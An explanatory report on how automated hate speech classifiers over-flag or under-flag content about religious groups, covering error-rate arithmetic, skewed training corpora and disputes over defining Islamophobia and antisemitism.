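# Measuring bias against religious groups in automated hate speech detection

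## Hate speech classifiers and what bias against a religious group means

A hate speech classifier is a program that estimates whether a text attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a religion, a nationality or a sex. Platforms, newspapers and bloggers use classifiers to pick out posts to remove, hide or send to a human moderator, and researchers use them to measure how much hatred circulates online. Developers usually train a classifier on a mixed corpus, a labelled collection of texts that contains hatred of many groups, and then report one figure for its overall performance. That figure can be high even if the classifier performs poorly for one group. For example, it may often flag ordinary conversation about Islam or miss antisemitic abuse, but rarely make such mistakes for other groups. Measuring bias against a religious group means finding out whether the classifier makes these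 mistakes more often for that group than for others, and by how much.

Most published studies do not report this check in full. Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy reviewed 56 peer-reviewed studies of hate speech detection from 2017 to 2025. According to a summary of their review in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026), only 20 of the studies (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones. Some of these analyses may have covered gender or race but not religion, so the number that examined bias against religious groups may be lower than 20.

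### From text to flag

Most classifiers now in use are either fine-tuned models or prompted ones. To make a fine-tuned classifier, developers take a general language model and train it further on texts that people have labelled hateful or not hateful. The classifier outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1, and often a separate score for each kind of offence. Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, works this way. Researchers have relied on it heavily, but it will close on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023), a study of coded political language, defines the API's score as the estimated probability that a reader would perceive the text as having a given attribute, such as toxicity or an attack on someone's identity. A comment that scores 0.9 for toxicity is therefore more likely to be perceived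 as toxic than one that scores 0.7, but its content is not necessarily more severe.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a model that returns a yes-or-no flag for the whole text, plus a flag and a score for each category.

If a service returns only scores, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags a text. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found that all except Perspective API left this choice to the customer with little or no guidance. The customer also decides what happens after a text is flagged. A small blog may delete flagged comments automatically, while a larger site may send only borderline cases to a human. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, mentions intervening with accounts that submit flagged content, so a false alarm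 can affect a user's account as well as the post.

Small differences in score matter only because of the threshold. To illustrate this, Hartmann and colleagues averaged the scores of the services they audited. "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36, "Being Jewish is fun" 0.40 and "Being Muslim is fun" 0.42. All three sentences pass at a threshold of 0.5, but only the Christian one passes at 0.38. A site owner who lowered the threshold this way to catch more abuse would turn a difference in scores that users could not see into a difference in treatment.

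A prompted classifier is a general-purpose large language model that is instructed to classify a text, without further training on labelled examples. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four such models a short prompt that named the task as hate speech, allowed the labels "hateful" and "non-hateful", and asked for a label, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a brief reason. The model outputs the label directly, so nobody else sets a threshold. A user could in principle act only on high-confidence labels, but this works better for some models than for others. One of the four, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, reported a confidence of at least 0.9 in 84% of the cases it got wrong, so a stricter cut-off would remove few of its mistakes.

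### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

A yes-or-no decision from any kind of classifier can turn out in four ways. The invented numbers below describe 1,000 posts that mention Muslims, 100 of which human annotators judged hateful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hateful** | 70 (true positives) | 30 (false negatives) | 100 |
| **Not hateful** | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) | 900 |
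| **Total** | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate measures over-flagging. It is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags (90 out of 900, or 10%). The false negative rate measures under-flagging. It is the share of hateful posts that the classifier misses (30 out of 100, or 30%). Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful (70 out of 160, or about 44%). The base rate is the share of all posts that are hateful, which is 10% here.

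Precision is easy to confuse with the false positive rate. In this table, more than half of the 160 flagged posts are harmless, so precision is below 50%. The false positive rate is only 10%, because it is the share of all 900 harmless posts that were flagged.

None of these numbers shows bias by itself. A false positive rate of 10% may just mean that the classifier is mediocre. It becomes evidence of bias when the rate for comparable posts about Christians is, say, 4%. An overall score will not reveal such a gap. Wang and Song measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hateful texts caught and the share of harmless texts passed, and all four of their models exceeded 0.95. One of them, Hy4 Preview, still missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identically worded statements about other groups. (Muslims were among the groups in that test, and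 no model missed hatred of them significantly more often.)

Precision is a poor basis for comparing groups because it changes with the base rate even when the classifier's behaviour stays the same. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label random samples of all the tweets posted on one day in September 2022. On average, 0.7% were hateful. India had the highest rate of the countries and languages they covered, at 1.7%. At the error rates in the table, a classifier run on 20,000 Indian tweets, the size of their sample, would catch 238 of the 340 hateful tweets and wrongly flag 1,966 harmless ones, a precision of about 11%.

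Research corpora contain a much higher share of hateful posts than a live feed does, because their makers search for hatred. Hartmann and colleagues picked out sentences with common terms for minority groups from HateXplain, a widely used corpus of social media posts. Of the 4,140 sentences with a term for Muslims, 97% were labelled hateful, compared with 89% for Jewish people and 71% for Black people. On the sentences with Muslim terms, the classifier in the table would have a precision above 99%. A paper that tested it on them could therefore report nearly flawless results, even if nine in ten of its flags on a live feed were wrong.

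Real systems do badly when hateful posts are as rare in the test data as they are in actual use. Tonneau and colleagues tested publicly available classifiers as they stood in August 2024, along with two small prompted models. The best of them did not have both precision and recall above 50% in any language or country (recall is the share of hateful posts caught, or one minus the false negative rate). Those models are now old, but the arithmetic of rare events applies to their successors too. Rarity is also why hardly anyone measures bias against one religion on random samples. Religious hatred, mostly of Muslims, made up 41% of the hate in the Indian sample, or roughly 140 tweets out of 20,000.

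Raising the threshold lets through more harmless posts but also more hateful ones, so reducing one kind of error increases the other. On Civil Comments, a corpus of online reader comments, Hartmann and colleagues found that Google's moderation service missed 1.8% of the toxic comments and flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones. Perspective API missed 20.9% of the toxic comments and flagged 3.3% of the harmless ones. Part of that difference reflects accuracy (Perspective's developer, Jigsaw, also published the corpus, which may have helped Perspective), but part of it reflects a choice about which error to prefer. An auditor who reports only one of these rates can make either service look good.

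### Target, mention and author

"The classifier is biased against Muslims" can mean that it flags harmless speech about Muslims, that it misses hatred of Muslims, or that it treats posts by Muslims differently from posts by other people. Distinguishing between the people a text attacks, the people it refers to and the person who wrote it helps keep these meanings separate.

A text's target is the group it attacks, while an identity mention is any reference to a group, hostile or not. If a Christian journalist quotes an insult against Muslims in order to condemn it, the post has a Christian author and mentions Muslims but targets no group. Classifiers often mistake such posts for hate speech. Among the harmless tweets that received the highest scores in HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues found many that only reported someone else's hate speech, such as a question about whether a political scientist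 had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Over-flagging concerns texts that mention a group without attacking it, and under-flagging concerns texts that target the group, whether or not they use its ordinary name.

Measuring bias based on who wrote a post requires different data from measuring bias based on whom it targets. *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses two datasets, one that records the gender and race of tweet authors and another that records the targets of each text. Its results show that finding no significant bias of one kind does not rule out the other. Before any correction, the models were not significantly more likely to flag harmless posts by women or by non-white authors. On the other dataset, models of the same design missed hatred of Asian people significantly more often than hatred of Black people.

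This report covers over-flagging and under-flagging of texts about a religious group. It does not cover bias based on the author's religion, mainly because there is hardly any data on it. Posts are not labeled with their author's religion, and annotators usually see only the text. Researchers would have to ask the authors or guess from names and profiles, and guessing introduces errors. Even to identify users' countries, which is simpler, Tonneau and colleagues had to rely on the locations that users typed into their profiles.

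Muslims presumably write about Muslims more than other people do, so a classifier that over-flags mentions of Muslims will affect them more, and measuring this over-flagging captures some of the harm to Muslim authors. But a classifier could also react to Arabic greetings or devotional phrases in posts that never mention Muslims as a group, and a test built only from texts that mention the group would miss this. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier research that found a similar problem with race, in which classifiers misclassified African-American English as hate speech regardless of the subject.

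### Both errors at once

A classifier can be both too harsh and too lenient towards the same group. Amazon Comprehend, one of the services that Hartmann and colleagues audited, made both kinds of mistake with content about Jews. When the researchers took short, harmless sentences and replaced a Christian term with a Jewish one, the service gave the Jewish version a higher hate score on average. But it also failed to flag hateful posts that referred to Jews by a well-known slur. Hartmann and colleagues then read a sample of the service's mistakes across all groups. Neutral mentions of a minority made up 20% of the false alarms, and hateful posts that used an unfamiliar or altered name for their target made up 15% of the misses.

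Perspective API showed a related weakness. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* tested it on 237 hateful sentence templates, filling the blank in each with a group's ordinary name, a slur or a dogwhistle. A dogwhistle is a coded term that insiders understand and outsiders tend to overlook, such as "cosmopolitan elite" for "Jews". Although the versions were equally hostile, those with dogwhistles scored lower than those with the ordinary name. Even those with slurs scored lower on average, and the drop was especially large for antisemitic slurs. The study suggests that the system may not recognise some of these words as referring to a group.

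Together, these findings mean that no threshold solves the problem. If "Being Jewish is fun" scores 0.40 and a coded insult scores 0.30, any threshold low enough to catch the insult also flags the harmless sentence. A list of forbidden code words would not do much better, since most of them, such as "bankers", are used innocently more often than hatefully. The training data helps explain why the group's name affects the score so much.

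Prompted models can make the same mistake. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that classify memes, describes a harmless meme that two older models, LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, labelled hateful almost entirely because it contained the word "Jewish". Their explanations for the label described derogatory language that the meme did not contain.

Over-flagging harms speakers, such as a Muslim describing a holiday, a historian of antisemitism, or someone answering an insult. They lose their posts, and some begin to censor themselves or leave. Under-flagging harms the people under attack, who keep seeing the abuse and may also leave. Members of a religious minority are often in both groups, so a classifier that makes both errors can remove their replies while leaving up the posts they were replying to. In an interview in the Weizenbaum Institute's *Lost in Content Moderation* (2025), David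 Hartmann says that many platforms use the same few services, so one provider's errors can recur across the internet.

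## Why mixed training data leads to different errors for different religions

A classifier learns what counts as hateful from its training texts. Texts that mention Muslims may differ from those that mention Christians in their number, the share that are hateful and how openly they express hatred. Each difference can make the classifier treat the two groups differently, even if nobody intended it, and the effects do not all go in the same direction.

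### How a group's name becomes evidence of hatred

Researchers at Jigsaw trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. It was meant to find toxic comments, defined as those rude enough to make people leave a discussion, but early versions also gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". To find out why, Dixon, Li and colleagues drew up a list of 51 identity terms and compared how often they appeared in toxic comments and in all comments (*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, 2017). "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. The figures were 0.20% and 0.10% for "Muslim", and 0.10% and 0.08% for "Islam". "Atheist" was slightly rarer in toxic comments (0.09%) than overall (0.10%).

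Bayes' theorem converts these frequencies into the probability that a comment containing a given word is toxic. This probability equals the word's frequency in toxic comments times the share of all comments that are toxic, divided by the word's frequency in all comments. In the paper's general test set, which came from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. For "Muslim", that gives 0.20% × 9.6% ÷ 0.10%, or about 19%, compared with about 58% for "gay", 12% for "Islam" and 9% for "atheist". These values are approximate because the published frequencies are rounded. About four in five comments containing "Muslim" were not toxic, but a comment with the word was about twice as likely to be toxic as an average comment.

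The imbalance is far greater in datasets whose creators searched for hateful text. Hartmann and colleagues searched HateXplain for 34 neutral terms for minority groups and found that 85% of the sentences containing them were labeled "hateful". For the Muslim terms alone, the share was 97%.

A short calculation shows what such a share does to a neutral sentence. Take "My neighbour is Muslim", and suppose that the words other than "Muslim" suggest a 5% chance of hatred. Expressed as odds (the chance that a text is hateful divided by the chance that it is not), that is 5/95, or 0.053. If each word counts as a separate piece of evidence, Bayes' theorem says to multiply these odds by a weight for the word "Muslim":

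weight = [h / (1 − h)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)]

Here h is the share of training texts containing the word that are hateful, and b is the base rate of the whole corpus. If half the corpus is hateful, the second bracket equals 1. If h is 85%, the weight is 0.85/0.15, or 5.7, and the odds rise to 0.30, a 23% chance. If h is 97%, the weight is 32 and the chance is 63%, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags the sentence.

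| Hateful share of training texts with the name | Weight of the name | Score of a harmless sentence (5% without the name) | Score of a veiled insult (20% without the name) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 1% | 6% |
| 50% | 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 85% | 5.7 | 23% | 59% |
| 97% | 32 | 63% | 89% |

The last column shows that the classifier catches the veiled insult only if the target's name carries a lot of weight. A higher weight helps it catch real hatred but also causes more false alarms on harmless posts.

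The formula also shows why a mixed corpus matters. If every text in it mentioned Muslims, h would equal b, the weight would be 1, and the name would not help the classifier detect hatred. The name helps only when the corpus also contains texts without it and hatred occurs at a different rate in those texts.

Current classifiers can take context into account instead of multiplying fixed weights like this, and in principle they can learn that "my neighbour is" makes an insult unlikely. But as Dixon and colleagues point out, a model given too few harmless examples of a word makes no mistakes in training that would force it to learn the distinction. Later models did not solve this. *SS-BERT* (2021), a paper on toxic comments, cites a finding that classifiers built on BERT, a widely used language model, rely too much on identity terms and too little on the words around them.

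There is also experimental evidence that the imbalance causes errors. Dixon and colleagues retrained their classifier after adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most skewed terms. They tested it on made-up sentences that were identical except for the identity term. The sum of the differences in false positive rate between terms fell by 29%, whereas adding 4,620 random passages instead increased it slightly. So the imbalance explains part of the problem, though most of the difference between terms remained. The imbalance had been worst among short comments. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues later found, in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), that the first version of Perspective API's toxicity model was also most biased on short comments.

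### Base rates depend on the place as well as the group

The share of hateful texts among those that mention a religion can differ between datasets. In November 2017, Albadi, Kurdi and Mishra searched Twitter for neutral Arabic names of six religious groups, collected 6,000 tweets and had crowd workers label them. In *Hateful People or Hateful Bots?* (2019), they report that 59.8% of the tweets about Jews were hateful, compared with 56.4% for atheists, 49.5% for Shia, 36.1% for Christians, 11.6% for Sunnis and 2.4% for Muslims in general. They also cite a study of English tweets that mentioned Islam after the 2015 Paris attacks, which found that 17% attacked Muslims.

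The base rate of the Arabic collection was 42%, so by the formula above the word for Muslims would have a weight of about 0.03. Even if the rest of a post suggested a 90% chance of hatred, the word would lower the score to about 23%. A simple classifier trained on the Arabic tweets would therefore miss many attacks on Muslims, while one trained on HateXplain would wrongly flag many harmless mentions of them. The word for atheists was almost neutral on Wikipedia's talk pages, but it would raise a post's score if the classifier were trained on the Arabic data.

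The gap between 2.4% and 97% exaggerates the difference between Arabic and English speakers, because Albadi and colleagues searched for neutral names, whereas HateXplain looked for hateful texts. The ranking within the Arabic collection does not have this problem, because the researchers used the same method for all six groups. But it covers only a single month, and current events may have affected it.

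A group's name can also be an insult in one place and a plain description in another. In one Arabic tweet that annotators classed as religious hatred, the writer, who is not addressing Jews, complains of bad treatment and asks, "Are we disbelievers or Jews?" CyberWell (2026), an organisation that monitors antisemitism online, described a phrase that treats Jewish identity as an insult and that people also use against political rivals. It called for more expertise in Arabic-language moderation. If a developer pools Arabic and English data to get a larger corpus, the classifier may average these uses and misclassify both.

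### What keyword searches find and miss

The tweet about "disbelievers or Jews" comes from Mubarak, Hassan and Chowdhury's *Emojis as Anchors to Detect Arabic Offensive Language and Hate Speech* (2022). They note that fewer than 2% of randomly chosen Arabic tweets are offensive, and only some of those are hateful. Annotators would have to read more than 50,000 random tweets to find 1,000 offensive ones, so most corpus makers search for hatred instead, and their search terms largely determine the base rate. By Mubarak and colleagues' count, 45% of the tweets in the collection described by Albadi and colleagues were offensive. A search for a common Arabic way of addressing people ("O … O …") yielded 19% offensive tweets, and their own search for emojis such as pigs, dogs and shoes yielded 35%.

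The search terms also determine which groups the collected hateful tweets target. Of the 1,339 hateful tweets in the emoji collection, 641 concerned gender and only 38 concerned religion. A classifier trained on this collection would have few examples of religious hatred to learn from, even though religious hatred was easy to find on Arabic Twitter in the same period.

Searching with a list of hateful words also finds only the hatred its compilers already know. Mubarak and colleagues explain that offensive vocabulary keeps changing, that Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, and that Arabic attaches prefixes and suffixes to words, so exact matches often fail. A list can still suit a narrower purpose. ISD's *Religious and Sectarian Intolerance in Jordan Digital Sphere* (2026) used one to collect posts on X between September 2024 and September 2025, in a study of hostility among Jordan's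 Sunnis, Shia, Christians and Druze. But posts collected this way would make one-sided training data, with plenty of slurs but little of the hatred that people express through hints, jokes or stereotypes.

A classifier trained on such data should do worse on implicit hatred, and commercial services do. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, all five services missed a larger share of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, a corpus of mostly implicit hatred, than in HateXplain. Perspective API, for example, missed 75% in ToxiGen and 21% in HateXplain. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because a language model wrote the ToxiGen texts and most of the services' training data is not public. If the explanation is right, religions whose enemies mostly use coded language are most at risk of under-flagging. Antisemitic dogwhistles are the best-documented example of such language.

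Searches can also return too much from the same people. Hartmann and colleagues mention an early Twitter corpus in which one author wrote 90% of the racist tweets. A classifier trained on it may recognise that person's favourite phrases better than racism in general.

### The amount and style of the hatred

Even with careful sampling, a mixed corpus contains more hatred of some groups than of others. *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examines how much this matters. The researchers trained a BERT classifier on *Learning from the Worst*, a 2020 corpus whose labels include the target group, and measured the classifier's accuracy for each group. They also measured word overlap, the fraction of the most frequent words in texts about one group that are also frequent in the rest of the corpus. The model is old, but few studies have compared so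 many groups. The table shows 8 of the 15.

| Target group | Training texts | Word overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,652 | 0.65 | 73% |
| Jews | 891 | 0.70 | 83% |
| Muslims | 779 | 0.66 | 79% |
| Immigrants | 545 | 0.58 | 66% |
| South Asians | 274 | 0.51 | 86% |
| Arabs | 262 | 0.53 | 82% |
| Gay men | 217 | 0.43 | 43% |
| Black women | 144 | 0.45 | 41% |

Overall accuracy was 78%, but it ranged from 41% to 86% across groups. The classifier was much more accurate for Jews and Muslims, who each had several hundred training texts, than for Black women and gay men. The amount of data affects accuracy. When Shah and colleagues gave the classifier more texts about Black people, it became more accurate for that group.

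The number of training texts explains only part of the gaps. Women had the most texts but below-average accuracy, while South Asians had a sixth as many and the highest accuracy. Across all 15 groups, the correlation between the number of texts and accuracy is only about 0.36. Shah and colleagues suggest that style is another factor, because the classifier can apply what it learned from attacks on other groups only when the wording is similar. Word overlap fits this idea for Jews, Muslims and Black women but not for South Asians or Arabs, who had low overlap but high accuracy.

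The favourable result for Jews was not repeated on a second corpus. On HateXplain, the same kind of classifier was 57% accurate for Jewish targets and 75% accurate for Islam, against 77% overall. How well classifiers detect antisemitism may therefore depend on the corpus. Accuracy also combines false positives and false negatives, so these figures cannot show whether the classifier flagged too many texts or too few. Some groups may have had very few test texts, since the minimum was 25. With a sample that small, a true accuracy of 80% could easily be measured as 65% or 95%.

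None of the 15 groups was Hindu, Sikh or Buddhist. Such gaps are hard to see because descriptions of datasets often refer only to "religion". In *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024) reviewed 492 datasets published up to March 2022 and found that 32% named religion as a target. Religion was the most common target in Arabic, Turkish and Indonesian datasets, but 61% of the datasets were in English, where race was the most common. They also searched 15 widely used datasets for words referring to different kinds of groups. In some, up to 16% of the texts containing such a word mentioned a kind of group that the dataset's creators had not set out to cover. They warn that a classifier may behave unpredictably towards these groups.

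### What this predicts for different religions

These causes suggest that a classifier will over-flag harmless mentions of a religion if its training corpus contains many attacks on that religion, because the religion's name becomes strong evidence of hatred. If a religion hardly appears in the corpus, its name carries little weight, and the corpus also contains few of the slurs and stereotypes used against it. The classifier then under-flags veiled insults because it scores them no higher than their other words justify, as in the 50% row of the first table. In English corpora, Muslims and Jews should therefore suffer more from over-flagging, and Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists more from under-flagging.

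There is fairly good evidence that false positives are more common for religious groups whose mentions are more often in toxic comments. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias* (Vaidya, Mai and Ning, 2019) reports that 14.9% of the comments mentioning Muslims in Civil Comments were toxic, compared with 10.3% for Jews and 5.6% for Christians. Of nine groups, the four with the highest false positive rates included Muslims and Jews but not Christians. Borkan and colleagues tested Perspective API on the same corpus. Jews were among the groups for which the scores of harmless comments were skewed upwards most, and Christians were among those for which they were skewed least.

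However, the base rate does not fully predict errors, so an auditor cannot infer the error rate for a religion from the share of training texts mentioning it that are hateful. In the figures from Vaidya and colleagues, 17.8% of comments mentioning white people were toxic, more than for Muslims or Jews, but white people were not among the four groups with the highest false positive rates. Perhaps "white" has so many other uses that it is a poor clue to toxicity.

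The second half of the prediction has hardly been tested. Borkan and colleagues let annotators mark comments as mentioning Hindus or Buddhists, but not Sikhs. They published results only for groups with more than 100 short comments, which excluded Hindus and Buddhists too. Groups with too little training data also tend to have too little test data, so the method fails for the groups where the prediction most needs checking.

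The limited evidence only partly fits this prediction. Dixon and colleagues tested both "Buddhist" and "Sikh" in made-up sentences. Judging by the order of the terms in their charts, "Buddhist" had few false alarms and many misses, as predicted, but "Sikh" had one of the highest false positive rates, just behind six terms for sexual and gender minorities. "Hindu" and "Mormon" were also among the words that contributed most to false alarms by Google's moderation service on ToxiGen, according to Hartmann and colleagues. A more cautious prediction is that errors for rarely represented religions are erratic. If a name appears in only a handful of training texts, a few hateful or harmless ones are enough to make its weight high or low.

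### Whether the causes carry over to prompted models

A prompted language model was not taught to classify with a single labelled corpus, so no one set of texts determines how much weight it gives to "Muslim" or "Sikh". Its training data includes a lot of ordinary writing about religions, including neutral writing about small ones, and users can instruct it in the prompt to disregard mere mentions. These differences should weaken the effects described above. But the training data also includes a lot of hostile writing, from which the model could have learned associations.

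In *Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models*, Elsafoury (2023) looked for such associations in BERT and two similar models before any training on hate speech. The test used 1,638 pairs of sentences that called a member of some group either something nasty or something nice. A model's score was the percentage of pairs in which it rated the nasty version as more probable, so a model with no preference would score 50%. For religious groups, the three models scored 52%, 54% and 58%. The scores were slightly higher for dominant religions than for marginalised ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Elsafoury suggests that the models may treat religion itself as taboo and link it with profanity whichever faith is involved.

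Developers often build fine-tuned classifiers on these same models, so some of the bias may be present before training on labelled text begins. Balancing the hate speech corpus would not necessarily remove it. The evidence is weaker for today's prompted models, which are far larger and have been further trained to follow instructions. Older prompted models, at least, could still give too much weight to a group's name, as with the harmless meme described earlier.

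Differences between places may be the hardest cause to remove by prompting. A short instruction to label hate speech does not specify whether "Jew" is a description or an insult in a given conversation, and a model trained mostly on English text may default to the English usage. If developers fine-tune a large language model on a mixed corpus to make it cheaper or more consistent, the imbalances in that corpus affect it directly.

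## Deciding what counts as hatred of a religious group

A classifier's error rate measures how often its decisions disagree with annotators' labels. A flag is a false positive only if an annotator, following a written definition, labeled the post harmless. The same flag may be correct under another definition, so changing the definition can change the same classifier's error rates. It can also change the gap in error rates between posts about two religions, if it affects posts about one of them more.

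Hatred of a religious group is hard to define because a religion is both a set of ideas and a community. A hostile post may attack a doctrine (the Trinity), an institution (the Vatican), a state (Iran or Israel) or the believers themselves. Few people would call a rude remark about the Trinity hate speech. But writers who hate the believers often attack the doctrine or the state instead, so a definition that excludes such posts misses some hatred.

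### One scheme for three religions

In *Addressing religious hate online*, Ramponi and colleagues (2022) drew up a labelling scheme for Judaism, Christianity and Islam. They define religious hate as indiscriminately hostile attitudes or emotions towards a religion or its followers. Annotators work through up to five levels.

| Level | Question | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the post abusive? | Abusive; not abusive |
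| 2 | What does it attack? | A protected group, or a person as a member of one; an individual; others, such as institutions, countries and governments; no identifiable target |
| 3 | Which kind of group? | Religious hate; racism (including ethnicity and nationality); misogyny; others |
| 4 | Which religion? | Anti-Christianity; anti-Islam; anti-Judaism |
| 5 | In what form? | Animosity (implicit hostility); derogation and dehumanisation; threatening language; abusive humour |

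Level 2 separates believers from states, institutions and individuals. An attack on the Iranian government counts as "others", and a personal insult to the Pope counts as "individual". In the Italian data, "Bergoglio", Pope Francis's surname, was among the words most indicative of abuse but not among the 15 most indicative of religious hate.

There is no such exception for doctrine. In one English tweet in the animosity category, the user asks whether Muhammad and the Quran are not "rather superfluous", since the Bible and Christ came first. A Christian theologian could argue much the same without ill will towards Muslims.

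The researchers collected tweets from December 2020 to August 2021 by searching for neutral religious terms.

| | English | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 7,028 | 3,000 |
| Abusive | 1,007 | 954 |
| Religious hate | 663 | 557 |
| Anti-Christianity | 219 | 94 |
| Anti-Islam | 265 | 338 |
| Anti-Judaism | 179 | 143 |

The Italian figures for the three religions add up to more than 557 because a tweet could attack more than one. Animosity was the most common form for every religion in both languages, from 56% of anti-Islam labels in English to 78% of anti-Judaism labels in Italian. A definition limited to explicit hostility would therefore exclude more than half of the hatred in this corpus.

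Three experts annotated the Italian tweets, and two of them independently labelled the same 20% so that the researchers could measure agreement. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.65 for abuse and 0.57 for religious hate, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If both annotators applied the religious hate label to 18.6% of tweets, its final share, chance would produce 70% agreement, and a kappa of 0.57 implies about 87%. The two trained annotators would then have disagreed on roughly 13% of all tweets, a large share when only 18.6% were labelled religious hate.

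Crowd workers labelled the English tweets, with up to five workers per tweet. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure for larger groups of annotators, was only 0.27 for abuse but 0.84 for religious hate. The second figure is high because workers chose a kind of group only for tweets that a majority had already classed as attacks on a group. They agreed far less on whether a tweet was an attack at all, which is the judgement that false positives and false negatives depend on.

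### Hostility to Islam and hostility to Muslims

Ramponi and colleagues adapted their definition from work on Islamophobia by Bertie Vidgen and Taha Yasseri. An early version of that work, *Detecting weak and strong Islamophobic hate speech on social media* (Vidgen and Yasseri, 2018), uses a definition that covers "indiscriminate negativity against Islam or Muslims", but the two classes that annotators applied mention only Muslims. Strong Islamophobia is explicit negativity against all Muslims. Weak Islamophobia is either subtler negativity against all Muslims or explicit negativity against some of them, such as a post about a terrorist attack that stresses the attacker's religion. A post that ridicules the Quran without referring to Muslims fits the general definition but neither class. Ramponi and colleagues kept the general wording, extended it to other religions and replaced the two strengths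 with four forms.

Three experts on British politics and prejudice labelled 4,000 tweets with these classes. They agreed more on strong Islamophobia (a kappa of 0.91) than on weak (0.74). Vidgen and Yasseri then ran a classifier on 109,488 tweets from far-right accounts. It put 47% of them in one of the two Islamophobic classes, including 14% in the strong one. The annotators checked 100 tweets that the classifier had labelled strong and judged 23 of them weak. Whether those 23 flags were false positives depends on whether weak Islamophobia counts as hatred.

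The UK government's *A Definition of Anti-Muslim Hostility*, issued in March 2026, is much narrower. It concerns Muslims and people perceived to be Muslim, and it expressly protects criticism, ridicule and insult of Islam. As well as crimes and unlawful discrimination, it covers stereotyping Muslims as a group with fixed negative traits, but only when done "with the intention of encouraging hatred".

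Javed (2026), in *‘Anti-Muslim hostility’ definition falls short, say senior Muslim figures*, reports that some Muslim organisations object to the definition's focus on hostility and intent instead of racism, and that the Islamophobia Response Unit will not adopt it. Meer (2026), in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, welcomes official recognition but finds the text weakest on structural racism. Other critics had feared that any official definition would indirectly introduce a blasphemy law, as Mata reported for the broadcaster LBC. Steve Reed, the minister responsible, replied that the definition safeguards free speech about religion.

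Here is how three invented posts fare under the broad definition and the narrow one.

| Post | Ramponi and colleagues | UK government |
|---|---|---|
| "Islam has nothing to offer that Christianity didn't offer first." | Hateful (animosity) | Not hateful (criticism of a religion) |
| "The Saudi government is a gang of thieves." | Not religious hate (the target is a government) | Not hateful |
| "Muslims are liars, all of them." | Hateful (derogation) | Hateful if the writer meant to encourage hatred |

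Suppose classifier A flags the first and third posts, while classifier B flags only the third. Under the broad definition, A makes no mistakes and B misses one of the two hateful posts, a false negative rate of 50%. If annotators infer bad intent from the third post, then under the narrow definition B makes no mistakes and A flags one of the two harmless posts, a false positive rate of 50%. An auditor comparing A and B would reach opposite conclusions under the two definitions.

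If the annotators see no proof of intent in the third post, none of the three is labelled hateful. Every flag is then a false positive, and the false negative rate cannot be calculated. This is a practical problem with using intent in labels, since annotators usually see only the text. In *Annotating Antisemitic Online Content. Towards an Applicable Definition of Antisemitism*, Jikeli, Cavar and Miehling (2019) left intent out for this reason and asked what readers were likely to take from a message. One tweet in their data came from an automated account that posts random lines of Shakespeare, including one that ranks a Jew below a Christian. The account's owner almost certainly meant no harm, but they thought the line might still convey an antisemitic idea.

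### Antisemitism and criticism of Israel

The main dispute in defining antisemitism is over which statements about Israel count. The most widely adopted definition is the *Working definition of antisemitism* (2016) of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental organisation that lists 43 countries as having adopted or endorsed it. Its core is short and rather vague, describing antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews" that can take the form of hatred. Most of the detail is in eleven examples. These include conspiracy myths, Holocaust denial and blaming all Jews for Israel's actions, but also holding Israel to standards that nobody applies to other democracies and calling the existence of a State of Israel "a racist endeavor". Under the definition, criticism of Israel similar to that of any other country is not antisemitic.

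A group of scholars in Jewish, Holocaust and Middle East studies published an alternative, *The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism* (2021). They define antisemitism as "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews". Of their 15 guidelines, five describe statements about Israel that are antisemitic on their face, and another five describe statements that are not. The second five include opposition to Zionism, boycotts, and evidence-based criticism of Israel's founding principles.

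The IHRA argues that countries need a common reference point, and says its definition helps organisations track antisemitism across borders and moderate content, including by training AI tools. The Antisemitism Policy Trust (2026), which defends the text clause by clause, notes that more than 250 British local authorities have adopted it. The Declaration's signatories reply that the IHRA text is unclear, that seven of its eleven examples concern Israel, and that it discredits Palestinians and others, including Jews, who criticise Israel sharply. Opponents of the Declaration see its clarity about criticism of Israel as its main fault. An opinion article in The Algemeiner, *Yet Another Attempt to Sanitize Anti-Zionism*, argues that the Declaration's real purpose is to let people call for the elimination of the Jewish state without being accused of antisemitism.

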